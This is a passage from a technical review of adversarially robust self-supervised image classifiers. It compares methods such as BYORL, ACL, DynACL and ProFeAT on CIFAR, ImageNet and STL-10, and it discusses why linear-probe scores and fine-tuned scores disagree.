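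Against ℓ∞ attacks with a budget of 8/255, BYORL is up to twice as accurate as UAT-FT when the fewest images are labelled. BYORL stops improving at about 5% of the labels, while UAT-FT keeps improving and is a few points ahead with most or all of the labels. Across the experiments, BYORL with 1% of the labels matches or beats UAT-FT with 10% to 20%.

BYORL's accuracy levels off early because it uses labels only to train a linear classifier. With 2,500 labels, it has about 250 images per class to fit that layer, and more labels can't change the encoder. In UAT-FT, each additional label can help improve the whole network by making the labeller better, which in turn makes more of the training targets correct.

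The ℓ2 results are stronger. At a budget of 128/255, BYORL reaches 65.43% robust accuracy with 500 labels and only CIFAR-10 images. The best earlier supervised network that Gowal and colleagues cite for this setting scored 69.24% with all 50,000 labels. With 500,000 additional unlabelled images and a network twice as wide, BYORL reaches 75.50% with 500 labels and 77.61% with all of them, compared with 72.91% for the best earlier method. Using 99% fewer labels therefore lowers BYORL's robust accuracy by only about 2 points.

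However, the 75.50% depends on more than 500 labels. Gowal and colleagues used additional images that Carmon and colleagues had selected from a collection of 80 million small web images, using a classifier trained on all the CIFAR-10 labels. Carmon and colleagues expect that selecting images with fewer labels would make little difference, because self-training tolerated many irrelevant images in their tests. UAT-FT had the same advantage, so the comparison is fair, but 65.43% is the better estimate of what BYORL can achieve with 500 labels.

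With 500 labels, BYORL is close to the state of the art only under ℓ2, although Gowal and colleagues describe it as close under both budgets. Under ℓ∞, BYORL without additional images reaches less than 44% robust accuracy even with every label, about 9 points below the AutoAttack score of the original TRADES WideResNet-34-10. With the additional images it reaches 52.75%, about 7 points below the 2019 network on RobustBench that also used unlabelled images. The differences in networks and attacks are too small to explain these gaps.

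Gowal and colleagues expected BYORL to have a larger advantage on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, because CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes and only about five labelled images per class when 1% are labelled. But they found results similar to those on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞. They suggest that, for a network of this size, BYORL's task of matching two heavily altered views of an image is too hard to combine with the ℓ∞ attack. This is consistent with the finding above that strong augmentation lowers the robustness of contrastive methods.

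### ImageNet

BYORL also works on ImageNet, whose images are larger and fall into 1,000 classes. Gowal and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with four times the usual width for 300 epochs on 128 TPU cores. The table gives the network's accuracy with an adversarial linear probe for three amounts of labelled data.

| Labels | Clean, ℓ∞ 4/255 | Robust, ℓ∞ 4/255 | Clean, ℓ2 128/255 | Robust, ℓ2 128/255 |
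|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 65.14 | 45.44 | 69.64 | 65.48 |
| 10% | 62.39 | 41.58 | 66.39 | 61.90 |
| 1% | 47.07 | 31.57 | 55.06 | 51.00 |

The ℓ∞ budget is half the usual one for CIFAR-10. With all the labels, BYORL is 1.6 points behind the best supervised result that Gowal and colleagues cite (47.00%) but ahead of Madry-style training (39.7%). Gowal and colleagues tested BYORL with a stronger attack than the one used for the Madry-style figure, so the comparison favours the supervised network in that respect. However, BYORL's network may have been larger, which would favour BYORL.

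With few labels, robust accuracy falls more than on CIFAR-10. Going from 100% to 10% of the labels lowers it by about 4 points under either budget, and going to 1% lowers it by about 14. BYORL therefore doesn't level off at 5% here. One reason may be that a linear classifier for 1,000 classes has many more weights to fit, with about 13 labelled images per class when 1% of the labels are used.

Gowal and colleagues point out that with 1% of the labels, BYORL's robust accuracy (31.57%) is higher than the clean accuracy of an ordinary supervised network fine-tuned on the same share (25.4%). This shows how poorly supervised training does with so few labels. They ran the pseudo-labelling method, UAT-FT, only on the CIFAR datasets, so their results don't establish whether BYORL beats it on ImageNet.

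### ACL and DynACL++ with 1% and 10% of the labels

ACL gets much better results with few labels when its encoder is fine-tuned. For this setting, Jiang and colleagues combined label-free pretraining with pseudo-labels:

1. Pretrain a network with ACL on all the images.
2. Starting from those weights, train an ordinary classifier on the labelled images and let it label the rest.
3. Starting from the ACL weights again, train adversarially on all the images with these pseudo-labels.

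In the last step, the network learns to match the labeller's full list of class probabilities, which shows how certain each prediction was. The loss also includes a stability term like the one in TRADES.

They compared this with UAT++, which has no pretraining, and with the same procedure after pretraining with Selfie, an older self-supervised method. All three used a ResNet-18. The table gives clean accuracy, accuracy under PGD and, in the last column, the accuracy of the pseudo-labels over the CIFAR-10 training set.

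| Method | 10% of labels | 1% of labels | Pseudo-labels at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAT++ | 70.79 / 50.43 | 41.88 / 30.46 | 37.67 |
| Selfie, then pseudo-labels | 72.16 / 50.37 | 53.54 / 37.75 | 46.75 |
| ACL, then pseudo-labels | 76.66 / 51.09 | 75.66 / 50.67 | 86.73 |

With 10% of the images labelled (5,000), ACL's pretraining adds 5.9 points of clean accuracy over UAT++ but only 0.7 points of robust accuracy. With 1% labelled (500), it adds 34 points of clean accuracy and 20 points of robust accuracy. The gap widens because UAT++ loses 29 points of clean accuracy and 20 points of robust accuracy when the labels are cut from 5,000 to 500, while the ACL network loses about one point of clean accuracy and almost no robust accuracy.

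Under AutoAttack, fine-tuned ACL scores 45.65% with 1% of the labels and 45.47% with 10%. The gap is within sampling error, so the additional 4,500 labels made no measurable difference. With 500 labels, DynACL++ comes within about 2 points of a fully supervised Madry-style ResNet-18, and with 5,000 it comes within half a point.

These scores can't be compared directly with BYORL's, because fine-tuning changes the encoder. That probably explains why a ResNet-18 pretrained with ACL can score higher with 500 labels than a larger BYORL network does with all of them.

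### Would better pseudo-labels remove the advantage?

In all of these comparisons, the labeller for UAT-FT or UAT++ learned from the labelled images alone. With a 1% budget, BYORL's encoder learns from 50,000 images and UAT-FT's labeller from 500. The unlabelled images are used only after the labeller has assigned each one a class. Ordinary semi-supervised learning is meant to avoid this waste by training a classifier on labelled and unlabelled images together. Carmon and colleagues noted in 2019 that such methods could probably improve their own low-label results significantly.

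The comparison by Gowal and colleagues lets us estimate how much a better labeller could help UAT-FT. UAT-FT trains on the same images whether it has 1% or 100% of the labels, so its result with 100% is what it would achieve with 1% and a perfect labeller. Under ℓ∞, UAT-FT with all the labels is a few points more robust than BYORL with all of them, and so more robust than BYORL with 1%. BYORL's low-label advantage under ℓ∞ must therefore come from errors in UAT-FT's pseudo-labels, and a good enough labeller would reverse it.

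The case that correct labels would let UAT-FT catch up with BYORL is weaker under ℓ2, because Gowal and colleagues describe BYORL as the more robust method there without limiting the claim to small budgets. The supervised network's 69.24% suggests that adversarial training with accurate labels can beat BYORL's 65.43%, but another group trained that network.

A perfect labeller isn't realistic with 500 labels, but the results of Uesato and colleagues suggest that one isn't necessary. Robust accuracy in their test hardly changed until the labeller's error rate passed 23%. The ACL labeller mislabelled only 13% of the CIFAR-10 training images after learning from 500 labels. The UAT++ labeller in the same experiment mislabelled 62%, far outside the range that Uesato and colleagues tested. Their own labeller had an error rate of 48% with 500 labels, so part of ACL's 20-point lead may reflect an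 unusually weak baseline.

Jiang and colleagues come close to testing the objection directly, because they keep pseudo-labelled adversarial training and improve the labeller. Robust accuracy rises with the accuracy of the pseudo-labels, from 30.46% with UAT++ to 37.75% with Selfie and 50.67% with ACL. However, the final network also starts from the ACL weights, so the gain could come from better pseudo-labels, better starting weights or both.

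Other figures from the same paper suggest that the pseudo-labels matter more than the starting weights. With all the true labels, starting from ACL weights instead of random ones raised robust accuracy under PGD from 49.36% to 52.82%, a gain of 3.5 points. With 10% of the labels, ACL's total gain over UAT++ was 0.7 points. If the starting weights help about as much at 1%, most of the 20-point gain there comes from the pseudo-labels. This is an estimate, because the starting weights could help more when the labels are noisy, since a pretrained network may be less likely to memorise errors.

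Weak pseudo-labels also don't make the network much less stable. With 1% of the labels, 73% of the test images that UAT++ classifies correctly remain correct under attack, compared with 67% for ACL. UAT++ is less robust overall because it gets most images wrong before the attack. Its share may be higher partly because it classifies only the easiest images correctly, but the figures fit the view of Uesato and colleagues that stability depends little on correct labels. A label shortage mainly harms clean accuracy, which ordinary self-supervised or semi-supervised learning can improve without adversarial training.

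The low-label results show that learning from unlabelled images helps a great deal when labels are scarce, but not that this learning has to be adversarial. One could test whether it does by fitting a classifier on an ordinary self-supervised encoder with 500 labels, using it to label the other images, and then training a network adversarially from random weights. Gowal and colleagues had a suitable encoder, an ordinary BYOL network that reached 94.76% clean accuracy with a linear classifier and all the labels, but they report no UAT-FT result with pseudo-labels from it.

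Such a pipeline would also need much less compute than BYORL. By the counts in the previous section, 1,000 epochs of SimCLR followed by TRADES would take 2,200 to 3,300 passes per image, depending on whether every view is counted, while BYORL takes about 82,000. If the pipeline matched BYORL's robust accuracy with 500 labels, there would be little reason to use BYORL for a single task with few labels.

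## Why do linear probes and fine-tuned models give different answers?

A linear probe measures how robust an encoder's features are after pretraining. Adversarial full fine-tuning changes the encoder, so it measures how good a starting point the pretrained weights are for supervised adversarial training. An encoder can have weak features and still be a good starting point. Label-free methods that differ widely under a probe therefore tend to score about the same after fine-tuning, and supervised training can score higher than they do on one test and lower on the other.

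### Scores before and after fine-tuning

The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, from the figures of Fang and colleagues. AdvCL is the version without ImageNet.

| Pretraining | Standard linear probe | Adversarial full fine-tuning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoCL | 26.12 | 45.02 | 18.90 |
| AdvCL | 37.46 | 48.58 | 11.12 |
| ACL | 37.62 | 49.46 | 11.84 |
| DynACL | 45.04 | 50.54 | 5.50 |
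| DynACL-AIR | 45.17 | 50.60 | 5.43 |

The scores span 19 points with linear probes and less than 6 after fine-tuning, but their order stays the same. 3SAT is an exception to this narrowing, since its lead over DynACL-AIR grows from 4.6 points to 16.2.

Fan and colleagues put a supervised encoder, trained Madry-style, through the same two tests. The next table gives their AutoAttack results for ResNet-18.

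| Pretraining | CIFAR-10, probe | CIFAR-10, fine-tuned | CIFAR-100, probe | CIFAR-100, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 42.22 | 46.19 | 19.53 | 21.61 |
| AP-DPE | 16.07 | 48.13 | 4.17 | 22.53 |
| RoCL | 28.38 | 47.88 | 8.66 | 22.38 |
| ACL | 39.13 | 49.27 | 16.33 | 23.63 |
| AdvCL | 42.57 | 49.77 | 19.78 | 24.72 |

The supervised encoder comes second on both datasets with a linear probe, less than half a point behind AdvCL, but last on both after fine-tuning. AP-DPE has by far the worst features, but fine-tuning raises its CIFAR-10 score by 32 points and puts it ahead of RoCL and the supervised encoder.

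This reversal probably occurs because the supervised encoder has already learned from these labels. A second round of training on them adds only 4 points on CIFAR-10, while the label-free encoders, whose features have not been trained on labels before, gain between 7 and 32 points.

RoCL's linear-probe accuracy under AutoAttack is uncertain in this table. Fan and colleagues list 28.38%, while Addepalli and colleagues list 23.38% with the same clean and PGD accuracy. One of the two figures is probably a copying error. If 28.38% is correct, RoCL's accuracy drops by 11 points from PGD to AutoAttack instead of the 16 given earlier, which is still the largest drop of any method in that comparison.

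### What each test trains

A linear probe trains only the final classifier, while fine-tuning trains the whole network. A ResNet-18 encoder turns each image into 512 features, so a linear classifier for ten classes has 5,130 parameters (512 × 10 weights and 10 biases). The encoder has about 11 million, so a probe trains fewer than one in 2,000 of the network's parameters.

To see what a probe can and can't change, consider how far a linear classifier's score for class a exceeds its score for class b:

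(w_a − w_b) · e(x) + (b_a − b_b)

Here e(x) is the feature vector, w_a and w_b are the weights for the two classes, and b_a and b_b are the offsets. An attack δ changes this lead by

(w_a − w_b) · [ e(x + δ) − e(x) ]

The encoder alone determines how far the features move, which is the part in square brackets, and a probe only chooses the weights. An adversarial probe can give little weight to features that the attack moves a long way, but this helps only if other features separate the classes and stay fairly still.

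In a made-up example, an encoder has two features, A and B. A cat photo has A = 1 and B = 3, a dog photo has A = −1 and B = −3, and the classifier outputs "cat" if its score is positive. An attack on the cat photo can lower A by 0.3 and B by 4 at the same time. If the classifier adds the two features, the attack lowers the cat's score from 4 to −0.3 and changes the answer to "dog". The answer stays "cat" if the classifier uses only A, because the score falls only from 1 to 0.7. Adversarial training of the classifier would favour using only A.

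If the attack could lower A by 1.5, no choice of weights in the linear probe would protect the cat photo. Only fine-tuning could help, by changing how the encoder computes A and B.

For the encoders in these comparisons, training the linear classifier on perturbed rather than clean images makes little difference. Fan and colleagues found that this raised accuracy under 20-step PGD by 2.4 points for the supervised encoder and by 1.6 to 3.6 points for RoCL, ACL and AdvCL. Under AutoAttack, Fang and colleagues report a gain of 3.3 points for ACL and a loss of 0.2 points for AdvCL.

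### Which layers make the network robust?

Gowal and colleagues tested robust and non-robust encoders with both kinds of linear classifier. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for ℓ2 perturbations of size 128/255. BYORL is based on BYOL, a method without adversarial training.

| Encoder | Classifier trained on | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| BYORL | perturbed images | 93.01 | 77.61 |
| BYORL | clean images | 93.19 | 77.09 |
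| BYOL | perturbed images | 91.23 | 0.05 |
| BYOL | clean images | 94.76 | 0.00 |

Nearly all the robustness comes from the encoder. Training the classifier on clean rather than adversarial images lowers robust accuracy by half a point when the encoder is BYORL. If the encoder is BYOL, adversarial training of the classifier adds almost no robustness.

Training the classifier on clean images lowers BYORL's robust accuracy somewhat more under ℓ∞ 8/255, from 52.75% to 50.94%. On ImageNet at ℓ∞ 4/255, it lowers robust accuracy from 45.44% to 43.83% with all the labels, but raises it slightly with 1% of the labels, from 31.57% to 31.99%.

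Training more of the network on clean images makes it less robust. When Addepalli and colleagues replaced the linear layer on ProFeAT's WideResNet with a two-layer classifier, accuracy under the GAMA attack fell from 52.24% to 50.00% on CIFAR-10.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness*, went further by training whole blocks of the network on clean images. They pretrained the first three blocks of a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with three invented tasks:

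- Selfie hides patches of an image, and the network has to pick the patch that belongs in a given gap.
- Rotation turns the image by a multiple of 90 degrees, and the network has to say by how much.
- Jigsaw shuffles pieces of the image, and the network has to identify the order.

They then added later blocks with random weights and trained either only those blocks or the whole network. The table gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under 20-step PGD.

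| Pretraining | Training with labels | Selfie | Rotation | Jigsaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | whole network, clean | 94.24 / 0 | 94.24 / 0 | 94.24 / 0 |
| none | whole network, adversarial | 84.72 / 47.22 | 84.72 / 47.22 | 84.72 / 47.22 |
| ordinary | whole network, clean | 95.09 / 0 | 95.45 / 0 | 93.93 / 0 |
| ordinary | whole network, adversarial | 85.56 / 50.42 | 86.66 / 50.95 | 85.18 / 50.94 |
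| adversarial | later blocks, clean | 78.93 / 6.30 | 86.83 / 18.22 | 80.47 / 2.68 |
| adversarial | later blocks, adversarial | 74.30 / 37.65 | 82.32 / 45.10 | 72.76 / 32.59 |
| adversarial | whole network, clean | 94.69 / 0 | 94.79 / 0 | 93.06 / 0 |
| adversarial | whole network, adversarial | 86.02 / 51.05 | 85.66 / 50.40 | 84.50 / 49.61 |

Training only the later blocks on clean images left robust accuracy between 3% and 18%, while training them on perturbed images gave 33% to 45%. Training the whole network on clean images left no robust accuracy, which agrees with the earlier result from Addepalli and colleagues.

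Depth probably matters because a linear layer's output changes in fixed proportion to the features. Several layers together can react sharply to small changes in the features, and training on clean images doesn't penalize this.

### Does the pretraining have to be adversarial?

Chen and colleagues found that ordinary and adversarial pretraining led to almost the same robust accuracy after adversarial full fine-tuning (50.8% and 50.4%, averaged over the three pretraining tasks). Both are more than 3 points above adversarial training from random weights. Adversarial pretraining was ahead only with Selfie, by 0.6 points, which is too little to mean much. Another table in the same paper gives a score for adversarial Jigsaw pretraining that is 0.8 points lower than the one used in these averages.

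A linear probe would give a different answer from fine-tuning. Ordinary BYOL features have close to zero robust accuracy even with an adversarially trained linear classifier, so a probe would rank any ordinary encoder far below an adversarially pretrained one.

Chen and colleagues conclude that adversarial fine-tuning contributes most of the robustness and that adversarial pretraining mainly speeds up fine-tuning. Their results support the first conclusion better than the second. Fine-tuning took 46 to 50 epochs after adversarial pretraining and 45 to 60 after ordinary pretraining, compared with 99 for training from random weights. Most of the speedup therefore comes from pretraining, whether or not it is adversarial.

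They also tried pretraining on images with random noise instead of attacks. After adversarial fine-tuning, robust accuracy was again about the same, at 50.23% for Selfie and 51.25% for Rotation. All three figures reported for Jigsaw are identical to those for ordinary pretraining, so they may be a copying error.

The 3-point gain from pretraining may be overstated. Chen and colleagues reported the version of each network with the highest clean accuracy. For the network without pretraining, that version came from epoch 99 of 100, by which time robust overfitting has usually set in. The pretrained networks came from much earlier epochs. Choosing every version by robust accuracy on held-out images would have been fairer to supervised training.

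Adding unlabelled images also affected the two kinds of test differently. Increasing the pretraining set from 30,000 to 150,000 images raised robust accuracy after full fine-tuning from 49.64% to 50.61%. Robust accuracy stayed at about 30% when the pretrained blocks were frozen and the later ones were trained adversarially.

The AP-DPE method, which combines the three tasks in pretraining, gave 52.22% robust accuracy after fine-tuning, 1.2 points more than Selfie alone, but its clean accuracy was 3 points lower, at 83.00%. Averaging the predictions of three separately fine-tuned networks gave 54.64% robust accuracy and 86.04% clean accuracy, but it triples the computation needed to classify each image.

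These tasks are older than the contrastive methods in the earlier sections, and 20-step PGD is a weaker test than AutoAttack, so the same result might not hold for ACL or 3SAT. Checking this would require fine-tuning an ordinary SimCLR or BYOL encoder with the same recipe. Neither Fan and colleagues nor Fang and colleagues include such an encoder in their main comparisons.

### Fine-tuned networks and TRADES from scratch

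Fine-tuned DynACL scores 50.54%, about 3 points higher than the 47.60% that Addepalli and colleagues report for TRADES on the same network. But their TRADES figure comes from a linear probe. As shown earlier, replacing a supervised network's own classifier seems to lower its score by two or three points. With its own classifier, TRADES would probably score about 50%, roughly level with the fine-tuned ACL and DynACL networks.

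The supervised baseline of Fan and colleagues is also weak. It scores 46.19% after fine-tuning, 2.8 points below the 48.96% that Luo and colleagues obtained by training a Madry-style ResNet-18 from scratch. Compared with that stronger network, AdvCL's lead falls from 3.6 points to 0.8, ACL's falls to 0.3, and RoCL and AP-DPE both score below it. The supervised method DAJAT reaches 51.48% without pretraining, higher than every fine-tuned label-free network described here except 3SAT.

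A fair comparison would use the same loss, augmentation and stopping rule to fine-tune networks from four sets of starting weights: random, supervised, ordinary self-supervised and adversarial self-supervised. The network with random weights would need enough epochs to reach its best robust accuracy. The difference in robust accuracy between the two self-supervised networks would then show what adversarial pretraining adds.

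The comparison would also have to include the compute used for pretraining, which for ACL is about ten times the total needed to train TRADES from scratch.

### Which test is more reliable?

Addepalli and colleagues prefer probes because fine-tuned scores depend on the recipe. Published scores support this concern. For RoCL's fine-tuned ResNet-18, Fang and colleagues report 45.02%, while Fan and colleagues report 47.88%. Separate pretraining runs may explain part of this 2.86-point difference, but it is larger than the 1.9-point spread between all four label-free methods in Fan and colleagues' results.

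Fan and colleagues also argue that fine-tuning makes robust pretraining less useful, because everyone who uses the encoder has to run adversarial training on the whole network. A standard linear probe takes much less computation, since each epoch needs only a forward pass through the encoder.

But probe scores also vary between research groups. Fan and colleagues report 42.22% for a Madry-style supervised ResNet-18 under the standard probe, while Luo and colleagues report 46.23%. AdvCL, at 42.57%, is therefore 0.35 points ahead of the supervised encoder on the first baseline and 3.66 points behind on the second. Probes also have settings that must be chosen. Addepalli and colleagues, for example, tried several learning rates from 0.05 to 5 and used 1,000 held-out images to decide when to stop training.

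Probe results also depend on the type of classifier. Addepalli and colleagues tested three types with DeACL and ProFeAT on WideResNet-34-10. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under the GAMA attack.

| Encoder | Linear layer | Two layers | Ten nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeACL, CIFAR-10 | 83.60 / 49.62 | 85.66 / 48.74 | 87.00 / 54.58 |
| ProFeAT, CIFAR-10 | 87.44 / 52.24 | 89.37 / 50.00 | 87.38 / 55.77 |
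| DeACL, CIFAR-100 | 52.90 / 24.66 | 55.05 / 22.04 | 56.82 / 31.26 |
| ProFeAT, CIFAR-100 | 61.05 / 27.41 | 63.81 / 26.10 | 58.09 / 32.26 |

ProFeAT beats DeACL in every column, but by varying amounts. On CIFAR-100, its lead in clean accuracy is 8.2 points with a linear layer but only 1.3 points with nearest neighbours. This suggests that ProFeAT's features contain only slightly more class information than DeACL's but arrange it in a way that suits a linear layer. However, ProFeAT's lead is 8.8 points with a two-layer classifier, which complicates this explanation because a two-layer classifier should be better at using information that a linear layer misses.

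The robust accuracies for nearest-neighbour classifiers are probably overestimates. Addepalli and colleagues built the attacks against a linear classifier, then tested the nearest-neighbour classifier on the resulting images. An attack aimed directly at the nearest-neighbour classifier would probably lower its accuracy further.

Fine-tuning produces better classifiers in practice, so someone with the labels and enough compute would have little reason to keep the encoder frozen. Fang and colleagues report that fine-tuning gave every method higher clean and robust accuracy than its standard linear probe. For ACL, clean accuracy rose from 79.32% to 82.11%, and robust accuracy rose by 12 points.

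The standard linear probe is the right measure for an encoder that many people will use with simple classifiers. If the goal is the most robust classifier on one labelled dataset, the fine-tuned score matters, and supervised training from scratch is the baseline. A high fine-tuned score is weak evidence that the pretraining made the encoder robust, since non-adversarial pretraining can lead to the same score.

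### Transfer to STL-10

The two tests also give different results when the encoder is transferred to a new dataset. The table compares TRADES and ProFeAT on STL-10, using WideResNet-34-10. Addepalli and colleagues tested the probes with AutoAttack and the fine-tuned networks with GAMA, which usually gives slightly higher scores. They also fitted a new linear classifier after fine-tuning.

| Pretraining data | Test on STL-10 | TRADES | ProFeAT |
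|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | standard linear probe | 67.15 / 30.49 | 69.88 / 31.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | adversarial full fine-tuning | 64.58 / 32.78 | 74.12 / 36.04 |
| CIFAR-100 | standard linear probe | 57.68 / 11.26 | 56.68 / 19.46 |
| CIFAR-100 | adversarial full fine-tuning | 64.22 / 31.01 | 68.77 / 31.23 |

With pretraining on CIFAR-100, ProFeAT's lead in robust accuracy shrinks from 8.2 points under the linear probe to 0.2 after fine-tuning. With pretraining on CIFAR-10, the lead grows from 1.2 points to 3.3. The difference between the two attacks is too small to account for these changes. Fine-tuning can therefore either reduce or increase the advantage of label-free pretraining, and we can't predict from a probe result how that advantage will change.

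DeACL's ranking against TRADES also depends on the evaluation method. After pretraining on CIFAR-100, DeACL's robust accuracy is 2.2 points higher than that of TRADES with a linear probe, but 1.0 point lower after fine-tuning.

For Caltech-101, Addepalli and colleagues report only the fine-tuned results given earlier, so there is no probe to compare them with.

In the STL-10 probe results for ResNet-18, ProFeAT leads the supervised encoder by 8.7 points when both transfer from CIFAR-10. But the supervised scores are identical to those Fan and colleagues published for Madry-style training, so they are probably not TRADES results, although the table's caption labels them as such.

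The fuller results of Fan and colleagues show another reversal. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy on STL-10 for ResNet-18.

| Pretraining | From CIFAR-10, probe | From CIFAR-10, fine-tuned | From CIFAR-100, probe | From CIFAR-100, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 22.26 | 33.10 | 19.54 | 29.18 |
| RoCL | 18.65 | 29.40 | 12.39 | 27.55 |
| ACL | 25.29 | 32.50 | 21.75 | 28.68 |
| AdvCL | 25.74 | 34.70 | 20.86 | 30.51 |

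ACL beats the supervised encoder by 2 to 3 points under the linear probe but trails it by about half a point after fine-tuning. On the original datasets, by contrast, the supervised encoder was ahead under the probe and ACL was ahead after fine-tuning.

One possible explanation for both patterns is that supervised features suit the classes they were trained on, which helps a linear probe more on the same dataset than on a new one. During fine-tuning, the supervised encoder would gain little from labels it has already used, but the STL-10 labels are new to both encoders. The half-point differences after fine-tuning are small enough to be chance, so it is safer to conclude that the supervised encoder catches up with ACL.

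### BYORL and UAT-FT on new datasets

Gowal and colleagues compared BYORL and UAT-FT encoders trained on CIFAR-10 by fitting adversarial linear probes on STL-10 and CIFAR-100. UAT-FT is the pseudo-labelling method from the previous section, and it is the same as Madry-style training when all the labels are used. The percentages below are shares of the labels in the new dataset, and the results are robust accuracies.

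| New dataset and labels | BYORL, ℓ2 128/255 | UAT-FT, ℓ2 128/255 | BYORL, ℓ∞ 8/255 | UAT-FT, ℓ∞ 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10, 1% | 33.85 | 37.71 | 24.18 | 23.47 |
| STL-10, 10% | 53.23 | 42.16 | 36.30 | 36.52 |
| STL-10, 100% | 57.88 | 53.23 | 37.28 | 37.79 |
| CIFAR-100, 1% | 10.09 | 3.68 | 5.28 | 2.18 |
| CIFAR-100, 10% | 22.51 | 10.80 | 10.12 | 4.88 |
| CIFAR-100, 100% | 28.24 | 14.43 | 14.82 | 7.21 |

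On CIFAR-100, BYORL's robust accuracy is at least roughly double UAT-FT's at every label budget. On STL-10, the two are about equal under ℓ∞ attacks. Another table in the paper lists BYORL's STL-10 score with all labels as 37.79%, the figure given here for UAT-FT, but the half-point difference between the two reported BYORL scores doesn't affect the comparison.

The choice of new dataset probably explains much of this. STL-10 shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10, so an encoder that has learned to separate only the CIFAR-10 classes is still useful. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes that differ from CIFAR-10's, and separating them requires information that a supervised encoder may have discarded.

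Gowal and colleagues describe BYORL's transferred features as equivalent or better, but UAT-FT scores 3.9 points higher under ℓ2 with 1% of the STL-10 labels. Those labels cover only 50 images, so the choice of images could have affected the result.

A classifier trained on clean images also loses more robustness when the new classes are unfamiliar. Under ℓ∞, replacing an adversarially trained classifier with one trained on clean images lowers BYORL's robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 14.82% to 12.21%, a loss of nearly a fifth. On STL-10, the same change lowers it by 1.3 points from 37.79%. Gowal and colleagues report no fine-tuned results for BYORL, so it is unclear whether its large lead on CIFAR-100 would remain after fine-tuning.

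### ImageNet encoders without adversarial training

*Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) found a similar difference between frozen and fine-tuned encoders on larger images. It compared seven self-supervised ResNet-50 encoders with a supervised one, all trained on ImageNet without adversarial training.

The table gives accuracy with frozen encoders, first on clean images and then averaged over several attacks. The transfer columns average accuracy over smaller image-recognition datasets, each with its own linear classifier.

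| Encoder | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked | Transfer, clean | Transfer, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 76.1 | 34.5 | 74.6 | 31.2 |
| MoCoV3 | 74.6 | 40.5 | 80.5 | 40.3 |
| BYOL | 74.6 | 38.9 | 78.7 | 36.6 |
| VICReg | 71.3 | 37.0 | 79.9 | 37.7 |
| Barlow Twins | 71.2 | 36.5 | 80.3 | 37.8 |
| DINO | 75.3 | 34.2 | 80.7 | 35.6 |
| SwAV | 75.3 | 32.6 | 79.2 | 32.4 |
| SimCLR | 68.9 | 32.1 | 73.1 | 33.0 |

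All seven self-supervised encoders beat the supervised one under attack on the transfer datasets, but only four do on ImageNet. The study's claim that self-supervised models are consistently more robust on ImageNet is therefore too strong. Even by the study's preferred measure, the percentage of clean accuracy lost, DINO ties with the supervised encoder and SwAV does worse.

The gap between self-supervised and supervised encoders narrows considerably when the whole network is fine-tuned on a transfer dataset. This matches the pattern for adversarially trained encoders, although here the fine-tuning doesn't aim to make the network robust.

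The attacked scores are high for networks without adversarial training because the averages include weaker attacks. Some of these attacks apply the same perturbation to every image in a dataset, which is much less effective than designing one for each image. Ordinary SimCLR and supervised networks on CIFAR-10 score 0% under AutoAttack at 8/255. The ImageNet results therefore can't predict which encoder would be more robust after adversarial training.

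The self-supervised methods differ from each other more than they differ from supervised training. Three versions of the contrastive method MoCo lost 71%, 52% and 46% of their clean accuracy under attack, compared with 55% for the supervised encoder. The study attributes most of the improvement between the first two versions to a nonlinear projector, and the third version's further gain to larger batches and an extra prediction network like the one in BYOL. However, these versions differ in several ways at once.

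The advantage of self-supervised encoders also shrinks in tasks other than classification. In segmentation, where a network labels every pixel, the self-supervised encoders score between 18.9 and 20.5 under attack, and the supervised encoder scores 16.5. In detection, where the network locates people in photographs, the self-supervised encoders score between 13.1 and 22.0, a range that includes the supervised encoder's 18.0.
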